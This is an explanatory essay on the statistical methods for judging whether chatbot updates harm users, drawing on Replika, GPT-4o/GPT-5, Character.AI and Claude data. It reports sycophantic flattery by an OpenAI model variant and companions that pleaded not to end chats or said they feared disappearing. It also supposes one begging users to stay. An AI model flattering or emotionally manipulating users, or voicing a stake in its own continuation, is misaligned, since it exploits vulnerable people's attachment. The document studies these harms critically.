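When students use an assistant for homework, its mix of conversations changes with the school calendar. Suppose homework makes up 30 of every 100 conversations in term time and is never flagged, while 2% of the other 70 are flagged. The overall rate is 1.4%. In the holidays, homework falls to 10 conversations while the other 70 and their flag rate stay the same, so the overall rate rises to 1.75%, then falls back when term starts in the autumn.

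The school calendar is unlikely to explain the whole rise in disempowerment potential in Claude's data, because the rate was higher in autumn 2025 than in autumn 2024. The calendar could still have contributed to the jump in June. The summer peak in signs of false beliefs looks more like a seasonal pattern, but one summer of data is not enough to tell.

News coverage can change both who uses an assistant and what they ask it. According to Dai and colleagues, the earliest press report they know of about psychosis linked to ChatGPT appeared in May 2025, and stories about the psychological effects of chatbots soon became much more common. A reader of one of these stories may ask Claude whether she is losing touch with reality, and a classifier may well flag the conversation. Nobody has measured whether this happened on a large scale, but the coverage began in the same month as Claude 4's release.

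Anthropic also changed the product at almost the same time. BGR's *Claude AI just got two free features users will love* (2025) reports that a voice mode and free web search arrived the week after Claude 4. Search had previously been only for subscribers, according to Engadget's *Anthropic brings web search to free Claude users*, so the change gave people an extra reason to use Claude without paying.

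Any of these could have changed the mix of conversations. Voice mode, for example, may have attracted people who wanted emotional engagement, as it seems to have done on ChatGPT. Anthropic also released voice mode in stages, and Willison (2025) wrote in *Using voice mode on Claude Mobile Apps* on 31 May that he still didn't have it. A staged release can produce a gradual rise, so a rise without a sudden jump could come from either a slow change in users or a feature slowly reaching more of them.

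Newer models raise the same problem. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list a change on 25 August 2026 that let Claude remember things across its chat and Cowork products, and the launch of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 a week later. With the memory change, a message about a bad day may now come with a record of the user's divorce. An analyst who compares September with August is therefore comparing different models in different contexts.

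A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a company gives the model before the user's first message. Edits to it are harder to see from outside because they can change the assistant's behaviour without changing the model's name. OpenAI has made such edits during the lifetime of a single version.

### How close together releases fall

Dai and colleagues list 12 major ChatGPT releases between March 2023 and August 2025, or one every 81 days on average. About 70% of the days in that period fall within 30 days of one of them, so a trend that changed direction on a random day would probably have a release nearby. A change within a month of a release is therefore weak evidence that the new model caused it.

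The list leaves out many smaller changes. In 2024, OpenAI began letting people use ChatGPT without an account on 1 April, shortened ChatGPT's responses on 11 April, introduced memory on 29 April and released GPT-4o on 13 May. An analyst studying emotional use would want to know about all four, because they affect who can use ChatGPT, how it responds and what information it stores about the user.

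Posts about therapy and about feeling attached to ChatGPT began to rise faster around this time. To date the change, Dai and colleagues fitted a line to each topic's share of posts and allowed the line to bend only on the 12 release dates. Both lines bent on the day of the GPT-4o release. But the introduction of memory was not among the 12 dates, and they had averaged the data over 30 days, which blurs events two weeks apart. If memory had caused the change, the method would probably still have placed the bend on the GPT-4o release date.

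The researchers mention memory as a possible complication and don't make a formal causal claim. The trends for several related topics changed direction at the GPT-4o release or the next release on the list. This is fairly strong evidence that something changed in the middle of 2024, but much weaker evidence that GPT-4o's personality was the cause.

### When the classifier changes

A company that updates its classifier can accidentally create a trend. Suppose 1% of conversations have a problem, and the classifier catches 80% of them but also wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It then flags about 1.3% of all conversations. If a new version catches just as many real cases but wrongly flags 1% of the rest, the flagged rate rises to about 1.8%. This small increase in false alarms raises the flagged rate by more than a third because 99% of conversations have no problem.

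Dai and colleagues show how much the choice of classifier can affect when a trend is detected. Their monitoring system learns topics from past posts and raises an alert when one becomes substantially more common. They tested it on the same posts with topics learned by different dates. With topics learned by March 2023, the system never raised an alert about therapy. With topics learned by September 2023, the closest match was "medical and psychological advice", which triggered an alert in November or December 2024, depending on when monitoring began. With topics learned by April 2024, a more specific topic about relying on AI as a therapist or confidant triggered an alert on 20 October 2024.

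Sharma and colleagues applied the same classifier to every month, but its accuracy could still have changed if people began to write about their troubles differently. The classifier gave exactly the same severity level as a human rater in 74% of the 50 conversations they compared. That sample is too small to show whether the classifier was equally accurate at the beginning and end of the year.

### Tenure, date and sign-up

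Sharma and colleagues suggest that people may become more willing to be vulnerable as they get used to Claude, which would be an effect of tenure. The users may also have changed, or Claude may have. One might hope to separate these explanations by recording how long each person has been using the assistant, when each conversation took place and when each person signed up. But any two of these determine the third:

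tenure = date of conversation − date of sign-up

Someone who signed up in January and is chatting in March has a tenure of two months, and no one else can have the same two dates with a different tenure. An analyst therefore can't hold two of the three constant while varying the other. Suppose a company finds these flagged rates:

| Signed up | Rate in January | Rate in February | Rate in March |
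|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| February | | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| March | | | 1.0% |

Two explanations fit the table equally well. The more natural one is that everyone starts at 1.0% and becomes more dependent by 0.1 percentage points a month, while neither the assistant nor the kind of person who signs up changes. The other is that the assistant is getting worse by 0.1 points a month for everyone, while each month's new users are 0.1 points less prone to flagged conversations than the previous month's. More users or more months of data wouldn't help distinguish them, because both predict the same value for every cell.

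If the effects of tenure, date and sign-up are straight lines with slopes *a*, *p* and *c*, then the slopes *a* + *k*, *p* − *k* and *c* + *k* fit the data equally well for any number *k*. Demographers call this the age-period-cohort problem.

To break the tie, the analyst has to make an assumption that can't be checked against the table. The simplest is that people who sign up in different months would behave alike at the same tenure and on the same date, which sets *c* to zero. This is risky, because Hicke and Tomlinson found that later arrivals to Microsoft's Copilot had different habits from earlier ones almost from the start. Surveying new users before their first conversation could help test the assumption by showing whether later groups were lonelier or more anxious.

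The problem affects only the straight-line part of each trend. Suppose the flagged rate jumps in March among people who signed up in January, February and every earlier month. Dependence that grows smoothly with time can't explain the jump, because those people had been users for different lengths of time. Something else happened in March, perhaps a new model, a new feature or a news story, and the analyst still needs to find out which.

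### Partial remedies

If an analyst can measure changes in the context mix, reweighting can adjust for them by holding the mix fixed at that of a reference month, much as the study of GPT-4.1 did with its first week. Suppose that in May, as in the earlier example, personal conversations make up 10% of the total and the overall flagged rate is 0.58%. In June, personal conversations rise to 15% of the total and their flagged rate rises from 4% to 5%, while the rate for task conversations stays at 0.2%. The overall rate becomes 0.92%, but with May's mix it would have been 0.68%. The changed mix therefore accounts for about 0.24 percentage points of the rise, and 0.10 points remain to be explained.

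Narrower categories would catch more of the shifts within "personal conversations", but they would soon contain too few conversations for precise estimates. A topic that makes up 5% of the roughly 43,000 Claude conversations sampled each month has about 2,140. Splitting these into ten equal subtopics leaves 214 in each, and a flagged rate of 5% would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Reweighting also can't adjust for what the analyst didn't record, such as how readily each person gives ratings.

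Comparing the same season in different years helps account for holidays and school terms. If the flagged rate rose by 0.3 percentage points between May and June this year and by 0.2 points last year, removing the usual seasonal change leaves a rise of about 0.1 points. This assumes that the seasonal change was the same size in both years, which is doubtful for an assistant whose users are changing quickly. If students were half of all users last year and a fifth this year, school holidays will affect the rate less this year. Sharma and colleagues could compare only October and the first part of November across years, and any such comparison also includes the effects of a full year of product changes.

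A control outcome (epidemiologists say "negative control outcome") is something that the release should not affect but a change in users or seasons would. One candidate is the share of new users whose first message mentions a personal crisis. The assistant hasn't yet replied to these users, so its replies can't have prompted them to mention the crisis. If this share jumps in the same month as the flagged rate, the analyst has good reason to suspect that different people are arriving.

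Signs of vulnerability in Claude's data help separate changes in users from changes in the model, since people's troubles mostly predate the conversation. But the classifier was applied to whole conversations, in which Claude may have encouraged people to say more. Using only first messages avoids that problem, although a release can affect even these if publicity about a warmer model attracts lonelier people. First messages also provide little information about long-standing users, who may have become more open at the same time.

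To control for changes to the classifier, the analyst can save a few thousand old conversations and run every new version on them. Because the conversations stay the same, any change in the flagged rate comes from the classifier. This test won't show whether an unchanged classifier has become less accurate on newer conversations. To check that, people need to label a fresh sample from time to time.

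A stable control outcome is only moderately reassuring. The share of first messages about a crisis could stay flat while existing users hand over more of their decisions, which would raise the flagged rate for action distortion without affecting the control. It is therefore best to choose several controls, each sensitive to a different suspected cause, before looking at the results. If an analyst tries 20 controls afterwards and reports only the three that stayed flat, those three provide almost no evidence.

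## Comparing users before and after a model update

Studying a forced update avoids one of the main problems with usage data, which is confounding by users' existing traits. When a company replaces a model for everyone overnight, users don't choose the date, and those who were lonely before the update are still lonely the next day. Long-standing loneliness therefore can't explain an abrupt change in their conversations or posts. Researchers have studied updates to Replika, ChatGPT and Character.AI in this way. The standard method is an interrupted time series, which tests whether a measure jumps or changes slope at a known date.

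### A trend line with a break

Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, illustrate the method with Italy's ban on smoking in public places, after which hospital admissions for acute coronary events fell by 11%. The analyst fits one equation to the whole series:

Y = b0 + b1·time + b2·after + b3·(time since update)·after

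Y is the measure on a given day, and "after" is 0 before the update and 1 from then on. b0 is the starting level, b1 is the daily trend before the update, b2 is the jump at the update, and b3 is the change in the daily trend afterwards.

Suppose 5% of posts on a forum express distress on day 0, and the share rises by 0.01 percentage points a day. An update on day 100 adds 1 point at once and a further 0.02 points a day after that. On day 130 the old trend predicts 6.3%, but the actual share is 6.3 + 1 + 0.6 = 7.9%, so the estimated effect on that day is 1.6 points.

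The last term has to count time from the update. The original tutorial counted it from the start of the series, and Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2020) replaced it in a corrigendum. In the forum example, the original version would give b2 = 1 − 0.02 × 100 = −1, so an analyst would report a one-point fall when there had been a one-point rise.

### When the jump is an effect of the update

The pre-update trend, extended past the update, is used to estimate what would have happened without the update. That trend already reflects users' slow-changing traits, such as age or long-term anxiety, which is why Lopez Bernal and colleagues rank the design among the strongest available when randomisation isn't possible. But b2 is the effect of the update only if several conditions hold.

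Comparing users before and after a model update isolates the update's effect only if nothing else that matters changed at the same time. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) notes, for example, that ChatGPT gained memory across chats in the same month as the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025.

The comparison also assumes that users did not react before the update. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) cites OpenAI's notices about the final retirement of GPT-4o from ChatGPT, which the company announced on 29 January 2026 and carried out on 13 February. Users who grieved in the first week of February would raise the "before" baseline and make the measured increase after the retirement smaller.

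The data must cover the same people, or at least the same kind of people, before and after the update. A company's logs can come close to this in the days around an update. Forum data often can't, because an unpopular update brings in people who don't usually post.

Finally, the measure has to work the same way before and after the update. If a word list counts "lost" as a sign of grief, it will flag "I lost access to the old model" even when the writer is only mildly annoyed.

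One angry day on a forum tends to lead to another, so an analyst who treats 60 days of data as independent observations will be too confident about the jump. Hausman and Rapson (2017), in *Regression Discontinuity in Time*, warn that ignoring this dependence can also bias the estimate, as can a difference between short-run and long-run effects. For example, anger in the first two weeks after an update is weak evidence of how users will feel in six months.

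### Replika's removal of erotic roleplay

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. Replika responded by removing erotic roleplay for users everywhere, without warning, and companions that used to flirt began replying "let's change the subject".

In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. They compared averages before and after the update instead of fitting a trend. Posts containing phrases from a mental health dictionary, such as "I want to die", rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141.

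The total number of posts also quadrupled, from 93 to 374 a day, so the share of negative posts rose much less than their number, from about 25% to 38%. If the people who would have posted anyway carried on as before, with 93 posts a day of which 23 were negative, then 42% of the other 281 posts would have to be negative to produce the observed total. The share could therefore have risen this much even if none of the regular posters became more negative. The update very probably caused the extra posts, but they mostly show how many people came to complain, not how much worse the average user felt.

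To check this result, the researchers repeated the comparison around 3 February 2022, when the share of negative posts fell by 1 percentage point, compared with a rise of 11 points in 2023. They also looked at a different Replika update in June 2023, after which the share fell by 4 points. So neither the season nor updates in general can easily explain the reaction. But the comparison doesn't isolate a single change, because Replika tightened its age checks at the same time and may have adjusted its filters several times in the following days.

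Reading the posts helps show whether the update was responsible. Of 100 posts that seemed to concern serious problems such as depression, 34 explicitly mentioned a mental health struggle, and 32 blamed it on changes in the writer's Replika. These writers may be wrong about the cause, but a winter slump or a news story wouldn't lead them to blame the update.

De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that the posts alone can't establish causation, and they added surveys and experiments. In one survey, 101 users felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, though not as close as to a close relative. In another, 120 users imagined permanently losing various things and rated how much they would mourn each one. Replika scored 64 out of 100, above a favourite car, app or game character but below a pet, which scored 75. Both surveys recruited from Replika's online communities, where its most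 attached users are likely to be.

In an experiment, 320 users of companion apps imagined an update. Those randomly told that their companion had turned cold expected to mourn much more than those told that nothing had changed (51 compared with 8). An option to return to the old companion reduced the 51 to 39. Random assignment means that the scenario caused the difference, but users were predicting how they would react to an imagined event, so the experiment didn't measure their actual mental health.

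A further test is possible because on 24 March Replika let people who had joined before 1 February return to the old version. Lopez Bernal and colleagues recommend checking whether an effect reverses when the intervention does, but the Reddit data stop at the end of February. A researcher with access to Replika's records could also compare people who joined in the last days of January with those who joined in the first days of February. The two groups should be very similar, except that only the January group could return to the old version.

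### The change from GPT-4o to GPT-5

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. In *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) studied the reaction in r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum for people with romantic AI companions. They collected 2,464 posts and 39,403 comments and fitted an interrupted time series model with the release as the break.

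They measured tone with a dictionary that rates words from 0 to 1 on how pleasant they are (valence) and how much control they convey (dominance). Valence had been rising by 0.00017 a day and afterwards fell by 0.00033 a day, so b3 was −0.00050. Dominance had been rising by 0.00004 a day and afterwards fell by 0.00015 a day. The immediate jump in tone was small. By the hundredth day, valence would be about 0.05 below the old trend.

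The share of discussion devoted to creative work, such as pictures of companions, fell by 0.69 standard deviations according to the appendix (the main text has 0.76). Reactions to model changes rose by 0.85. Lee and colleagues describe these changes as immediate, but the statistic compares all days before the release with all days after it, so it can't separate an immediate jump from a gradual trend. They also argue that because talk about model changes jumped, the update probably caused the other shifts too. This doesn't follow, because people would discuss a new model even if something else were making the rest of the forum less cheerful.

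The way the researchers gathered the posts could also produce a falling slope. Reddit returns at most 1,000 posts per request, so between October and December 2025 they requested the highest-scoring posts and the newest ones, then added other posts by users they had found. The newest posts probably come mostly from after the update. The series would then consist largely of popular posts early on and include more everyday posts later.

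Suppose popular posts always have an average valence of 0.62 and everyday posts always have an average of 0.58. If everyday posts make up none of the sample in early August and 80% of it 100 days later, average valence falls from 0.620 to 0.588, or 0.00032 a day. This is almost exactly the rate the study found, even though nobody's mood has changed. These figures are invented and the real mix is unknown, but collecting every post from the period would show whether a changing mix explains the fall.

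More than one thing also changed in the months after the release. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) recounts that OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option within days. Many users had the model back by mid-August, so a decline in tone that lasted into the autumn can't be due only to its loss. ChatGPT also began sending some sensitive conversations to other models, and discussions of this rerouting had the least pleasant language of any topic in Lee and colleagues' analysis. Some of their interviewees had come to prefer private groups because of harassment, so the forum may have lost members.

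OpenAI was adjusting GPT-5 without telling anyone, so a study lasting several weeks would mix reactions to different versions. To try to avoid this, Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, collected 150 posts from just two days, 8 and 9 August, nearly all from X. Emotional attachment appeared in 58 of the 74 Japanese posts (78%) and 29 of the 76 English ones (38%).

The short window reduces the number of competing events, but without any posts from before the update, there is no earlier trend to compare the later posts with. Naito also searched for terms such as "4o", so the percentages describe people who were already talking about the model. Naito attributes the gap between languages to culture, but it could also arise because different kinds of people discuss ChatGPT on X in Japan and in English-speaking countries.

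Lai found attachment in a smaller share of English posts, about 27% of 1,482 with the hashtag #keep4o. About 13% expressed practical dependence, such as a business built around GPT-4o's way of writing. Only 381 accounts wrote the 1,482 posts, roughly four each. None of the three studies gives the share of GPT-4o's users who were upset, and none tests whether GPT-5 was actually colder. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) examines that question by comparing the models themselves.

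### Character.AI reviews by app version

When a company updates its app every week or two, researchers have many update dates to study. Munira and Manikonda (2026), in *The Day My Chatbot Changed*, matched 210,840 Google Play reviews of Character.AI, posted between May 2023 and September 2025, to the version of the app in use at the time. They analysed language and themes only in the 53,927 negative reviews, which gave one or two stars. They labelled a version a "shock" if its average rating differed from the previous version's by more than 0.3 stars.

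The average change from one version to the next was about 0.3 stars, so a "shock" is a change of above-average size. Many of these shocks could be noise. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.6 stars and two versions have 50 reviews each, their averages will differ by more than 0.3 about a third of the time even if users like both equally. Averages based on thousands of reviews would vary much less, so the threshold should depend on the number of reviews.

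App versions are also a poor guide to model versions. The language model runs on Character.AI's servers, so the company can change it without releasing a new app version, and many app releases only fix bugs. Users can also delay app updates, which reintroduces some of the self-selection that a forced change avoids.

The complaints were mostly about login failures, advertisements, content filters and worse conversations. A small subset mentioned addiction or mental health, with phrases such as "high chance becoming addicted". Angry and sad language was only slightly more common in shock versions. Munira and Manikonda did not follow individual users and say that they can't fully separate the effect of a version from outside events. Their data are a reasonable way to find releases worth examining, but a drop in star ratings could equally mean that the app had become more manipulative, less manipulative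 or harder to log in to.

### Placebo dates and comparison platforms

An analyst can test an interrupted time series by pretending that the update happened on other dates. If many of these placebo dates produce jumps as large as the real one, the real jump is unremarkable.

In *Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth* (2026), repeating the analysis on earlier dates weakened the evidence for an effect. The study tested whether optimising web pages for chatbots' answers brought them more visitors from ChatGPT. The regression estimated a jump of 82% at the date of the change (p = 0.001). But when the same regression was run on earlier dates, when nothing had happened, it produced jumps at least as large about one time in six (p = 0.16). The series had only 26 weeks before the change, and they were volatile. The forum data on GPT-5 should also be tested on earlier dates.

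*Placebo Tests for Causal Inference* classifies placebo tests by whether they alter the outcome, the treatment or the population. Replika's June update, for example, is a placebo treatment. The paper stresses that these tests need assumptions of their own to be informative. A placebo date shows how often jumps arise by chance, but it can't show whether the company changed two things on the real date.

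Comparison platforms help account for events that affect everyone, such as holidays or news. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 forums around 19 changes to AI companions, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after. For comparison, it adds daily figures from three unaffected forums, on films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, to the segmented regression as extra predictors. *Are We in Control?* (Manca, Mackay and Lewsey, 2026) compares this way of including a control with three others, such as analysing the difference between the affected and control series.

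For an average change, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10.1% immediately, and the odds that it expressed stress rose by 5.8%. The odds of suicidal expression rose by 11.5%, but the 95% interval includes zero. These shifts are modest. If 5% of posts expressed anxiety before the change, about 5.5% would afterwards.

The researchers usually included a change only if it had provoked a documented negative reaction, with an exception for shutdowns and complete loss of access. This tends to inflate the average because updates that nobody minded are missing. The researchers acknowledge this, and that some changes reached users gradually or had no precise start date.

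The more a comparison platform's users resemble ChatGPT's, the more likely they are to be affected by the update too. Film fans are unlikely to be affected by a change to ChatGPT, but they also miss much of the news that reaches chatbot users. Users of another companion app are more similar, but Lee and colleagues found that people responded to GPT-5 by moving their companions to other platforms. If grieving ChatGPT users join a forum about another chatbot, distress will rise there too, and the comparison will understate the effect. Comparing platforms also can't separate the effects of two changes that the same company makes on the same day.

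### Withdrawal and exposure

Even a perfect interrupted time series around the Replika update would measure the effect of taking erotic roleplay away. The effect of having had it is a different quantity. Suppose two companion apps both remove a behaviour, and their users score as follows on a distress scale from 0 to 100:

| | Before using the app | While the behaviour lasted | Just after its removal |
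|---|---|---|---|
| App that helped | 50 | 40 | 55 |
| App that harmed | 30 | 40 | 55 |

Both apps show the same 15-point jump when the behaviour ends, although the first had reduced its users' distress by 10 points and the second had increased it by 10. A study that starts a few months before the update covers only the last two columns, which are the same for both apps.

A strong reaction to withdrawal is good evidence of attachment and loss. It also matters for safety, because a company whose users can't bear to lose a companion has power over them and may find it hard to fix a dangerous model. But De Freitas and colleagues' participants expected to mourn a pet more than a Replika, and few would conclude that the pet had harmed or manipulated them. People can also evidently mourn an old version just because it is gone. In another of the experiments, people who imagined that their companion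 had simply become better at understanding language expected to mourn more than those who imagined no change (21 compared with 14).

Public distress can even rise when an update removes manipulation. Suppose an update makes an AI companion beg people not to log off, and lonely users take this as affection. Their posts may become happier, then sadder when the company stops the begging. An analyst who judged updates by the rise in distress would prefer the manipulative version to the corrected one. This is a practical risk, since safety or regulation was a reason for 15 of the 30 changes that Do and colleagues catalogued.

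To show that the behaviour was harmful while it lasted, researchers would need to measure users' well-being before and during exposure and compare it with that of similar, unexposed people, ideally with exposure assigned at random. Surveys just before the update would be too late to provide a baseline because users would already have been exposed.

A claim of manipulation also needs evidence about the replies. Lee and colleagues' interviews are more useful for this than their time series. Some participants described companions that were reluctant to end conversations or said they feared disappearing, and these displays of vulnerability often deepened the bond. With logs from before August 2025, an analyst could count how often GPT-4o did this and check whether it did so more with isolated people and whether they then stayed longer. Surveys from the same period could show what users believed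 was behind these pleas and whether they welcomed them.

When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's final retirement in January 2026, researchers had 15 days to survey its users before they lost access. They could measure users' distress just before the withdrawal, but most users had started using GPT-4o long before the announcement, and it was too late to measure how they had been without it.

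## Staged rollouts and randomised comparisons of versions

When a company updates everyone at once, an analyst has to infer from the earlier trend what would have happened without the update. A staged rollout gives a better basis for that estimate because the new version reaches some users before others. Users still on the old version experience the same holidays, news stories and exam weeks, so changes in their conversations show roughly the effect of those events alone.

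Suppose half of an assistant's users get a new version on 1 March and the other half get it on 1 April. From February to March, the flagged rate rises from 1.0% to 1.5% in the first group and from 0.9% to 1.2% in the second. Difference-in-differences subtracts the second group's rise of 0.3 percentage points, which happened without the update, from the first group's rise of 0.5 points, and so estimates the update's effect at 0.2 points. A before-and-after comparison of the first group alone would attribute the full 0.5 points to the update.

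### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook began at Harvard in February 2004 and opened to the general public in September 2006. In between, it added colleges one after another, and people could join only with an email address from one of those colleges. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, used this staggered expansion to estimate Facebook's effect on students. They found the dates when Facebook reached 775 colleges, mostly from archived copies of its front page, and combined them with more than 430,000 responses to a health survey that colleges ran twice a year.

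After Facebook arrived at a college, an index of poor mental health rose by 0.085 standard deviations more there than at colleges whose access had not changed. That would move an average student from the 50th percentile of poor mental health to about the 53rd. The researchers estimate that this is equivalent to a 2-percentage-point rise in the share of students with depression, from a base of 25%, or to about 22% of the effect of losing a job.

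The survey didn't ask students whether they used Facebook, so the researchers compared whole colleges, including the 15% or so of students without an account. This protects the estimate from self-selection, because lonely students may well have signed up sooner but couldn't decide when Facebook would reach their college.

The order of arrival wasn't random, however. The first colleges to get Facebook were larger and more selective, and their students already had worse mental health, which makes it harder to assume parallel trends. Braghieri and colleagues found no sign of diverging trends in the semesters before Facebook arrived, and allowing each group of colleges its own linear trend only lowered the estimate to 0.077. They also compared students who took the same survey at the same college but had different lengths of exposure to Facebook because they had enrolled in different years. Students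 with longer exposure had worse mental health.

### How a staged rollout can mislead

A company that updates its assistant in stages often starts with paying subscribers or people who volunteer to try new features. Their flagged rate may follow a different trend from everyone else's. In the earlier example, the flagged rate rose from 1.4% to 1.75% when students stopped asking about homework during the school holidays. If paying users are mostly professionals, their rate will stay flat over the same weeks. If an update goes only to them in June and has no effect, comparing them with other users will make it appear to reduce the flagged rate by 0.35 percentage points.

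Publicity about the new version can also reach people who don't have it. Someone who reads that the new version flatters users may test her own assistant with a silly business plan. Her conversation is more likely to contain flattery as a result, which makes the two groups look more alike. Staging the rollout by country would reduce this problem, but it would leave fewer groups to compare, and they would differ in language and school calendar.

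The third weakness concerns people who have already received the update. Suppose an update raises the flagged rate by 0.1 percentage points for every month that someone has had it. One group gets it at the start of month 1 and another at the start of month 3.

| | Before any update | End of month 2 | End of month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early group | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| Late group | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% |

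Over the first two months, the early group's rate rises by 0.2 points and the late group's doesn't change, so comparing them gives the correct effect of the update. Over the next two months, both rates rise by 0.2 points. An analyst who uses the early group as the control for the late group will wrongly conclude that the update did nothing, because the early group's rate is still rising from its own update.

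The regression that researchers most often use for staggered rollouts takes a weighted average of every possible comparison between groups, including those that use already-treated groups as controls. The economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed this in 2021, as Braghieri and colleagues explain. For the figures above, the regression would give an effect of 0.1 points, half the rise that each group had after two months.

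Newer methods leave out the faulty comparisons. In the Facebook data, four of these methods showed the effect growing over time, while ordinary regression showed it roughly flat. But the researchers could follow the effect for only two semesters, because after that they had no colleges without Facebook left to compare. AI companies often finish a rollout within days, which leaves hardly any time to detect a harm that builds slowly.

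### The A/B test behind the GPT-4o update

A company can remove the difference between early and late users by choosing at random who gets the new version, which is called an A/B test. With enough users, the two groups will have similar proportions of lonely people, students and programmers, and will also be similar in ways that nobody has measured.

Adjusting for measured differences is a poor substitute for randomisation. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes a 21-month experiment in which the music service Pandora randomly varied how much advertising people heard. When researchers tried to recover the long-term effects with observational methods, some with detailed controls, the estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

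OpenAI ran an A/B test before the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that engineers created many candidate versions and gave a few of the highest-scoring ones to some users. Four employees said that users preferred the responses of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

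The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt wrong. It was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. But OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, and its other tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. The company decided to launch because the people who had tried the model liked it.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. Users soon complained about the flattery, and by Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

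This schedule makes the episode hard to study from usage data. The only two days when everyone had the update, almost entirely without the new system prompt, were a Saturday and a Sunday, when people probably use ChatGPT differently than on weekdays. The version that OpenAI restored is also not a neutral baseline. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it dated from late March and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had included it among the updates he called too sycophantic. Comparing the two versions would therefore measure only the additional sycophancy.

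### Measuring the wrong outcome

Nothing in these accounts suggests that OpenAI's randomisation failed. The company looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If people like being flattered, a flattering version will cause higher ratings and more return visits, and a well-run A/B test will correctly detect this. Randomisation removes confounding, but it can't correct an outcome measure that rewards flattery. A larger test would only have given OpenAI a more precise estimate of how much people liked the update.

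The complaints that followed don't prove that the A/B test was wrong about the average user, since they came from people who cared enough to post. Fortune quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper's guess that this was a "New Coke phenomenon", after the reformulated 1985 cola that did well in taste tests but angered many loyal customers. People may enjoy a little flattery in a short trial and tire of it later. Most users may also never have minded it.

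OpenAI could have learned more from the same experiment by measuring sycophancy directly. Because it assigned versions at random, the two groups' first messages should have been similar. It could have used a classifier to compare sycophancy in the first replies, which would have been a clean test of whether the versions behaved differently. Later replies are harder to compare because each version influences what people write next.

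In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Whether a longer test would help depends on how people's reactions change over time. Sigerson and colleagues drew on a workshop of 26 experts, who agreed that tests typically last three days to three months and that effects rarely change sign afterwards. Netflix, for example, found that in 95% of 200 A/B tests, the launch decision would have been the same at two weeks as at two months.

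Changes to content quality are one of the exceptions, because their effect on usage can reverse over time. Facebook turned off several parts of its ranking system for a random group of users, including those that penalised clickbait. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but higher than in the comparison group after three months.

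If flattery, like clickbait, attracts people at first but drives them away later, a longer test would show the decline. But if flattery makes people dependent, a longer test of return visits would make the flattering version look even better. The company also has to measure something that flattery doesn't improve, such as whether people later regret decisions they discussed with the assistant. And it has to include people who seldom use the assistant, because short tests overrepresent very active users, as Sigerson and colleagues note.

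### When people don't use the assigned version

Random assignment determines which version a company offers someone, but not always which one she uses. Some people pick another model from a menu, and others don't open the app during the test. Suppose 60% of the people assigned to a new version use it, and 5% of those assigned to the old version use the new one anyway. In a survey at the end of the test, 1.10% of the first group and 1.00% of the second show signs of dependence.

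Comparing people by the version they used brings back self-selection. Suppose the 5% who would get the new version whichever group they were randomised to are enthusiasts, and 4% of them show signs of dependence whichever version they use. If the rate is 0.90% among the 40% who would never use the new version, and the two randomised groups are the same size, then 1.45% of all those who used the new version show signs of dependence, compared with 0.86% of those who didn't. Most of this 0.59 percentage point gap is due to self-selection rather than the assistant.

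The solution is to treat the assignment as an instrument, meaning something that changes which version people use but has no other connection with the outcome. The analyst divides the difference in outcomes by the difference in exposure:

effect = (1.10% − 1.00%) / (60% − 5%) = 0.10 / 0.55 = 0.18 percentage points

The assignment changed the version for only 55% of people. If the assignment affected nobody else, the whole difference of 0.10 points comes from those people, so the average effect on them is about 0.18 points. This estimate doesn't apply to the enthusiasts or to people who avoided the new version, and the enthusiasts may be the people an analyst worries about most.

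Assignment to the new version must also affect people only by changing which version they use. If the company emails the first group to announce a warmer assistant, the email could make some of them more attached to the assistant even if they stay on the old version. The calculation also assumes that nobody does the opposite of what the company intends, such as by switching to the old version only because the company offered them the new one.

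### How many people a test needs

The most serious harms are rare, and a small test will usually miss them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a new version raises this to 0.08%. With the usual 5% two-sided test and an 80% chance of detecting the rise, each group needs

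n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.0007 and p₂ is 0.0008. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The answer is about 1.2 million people per group.

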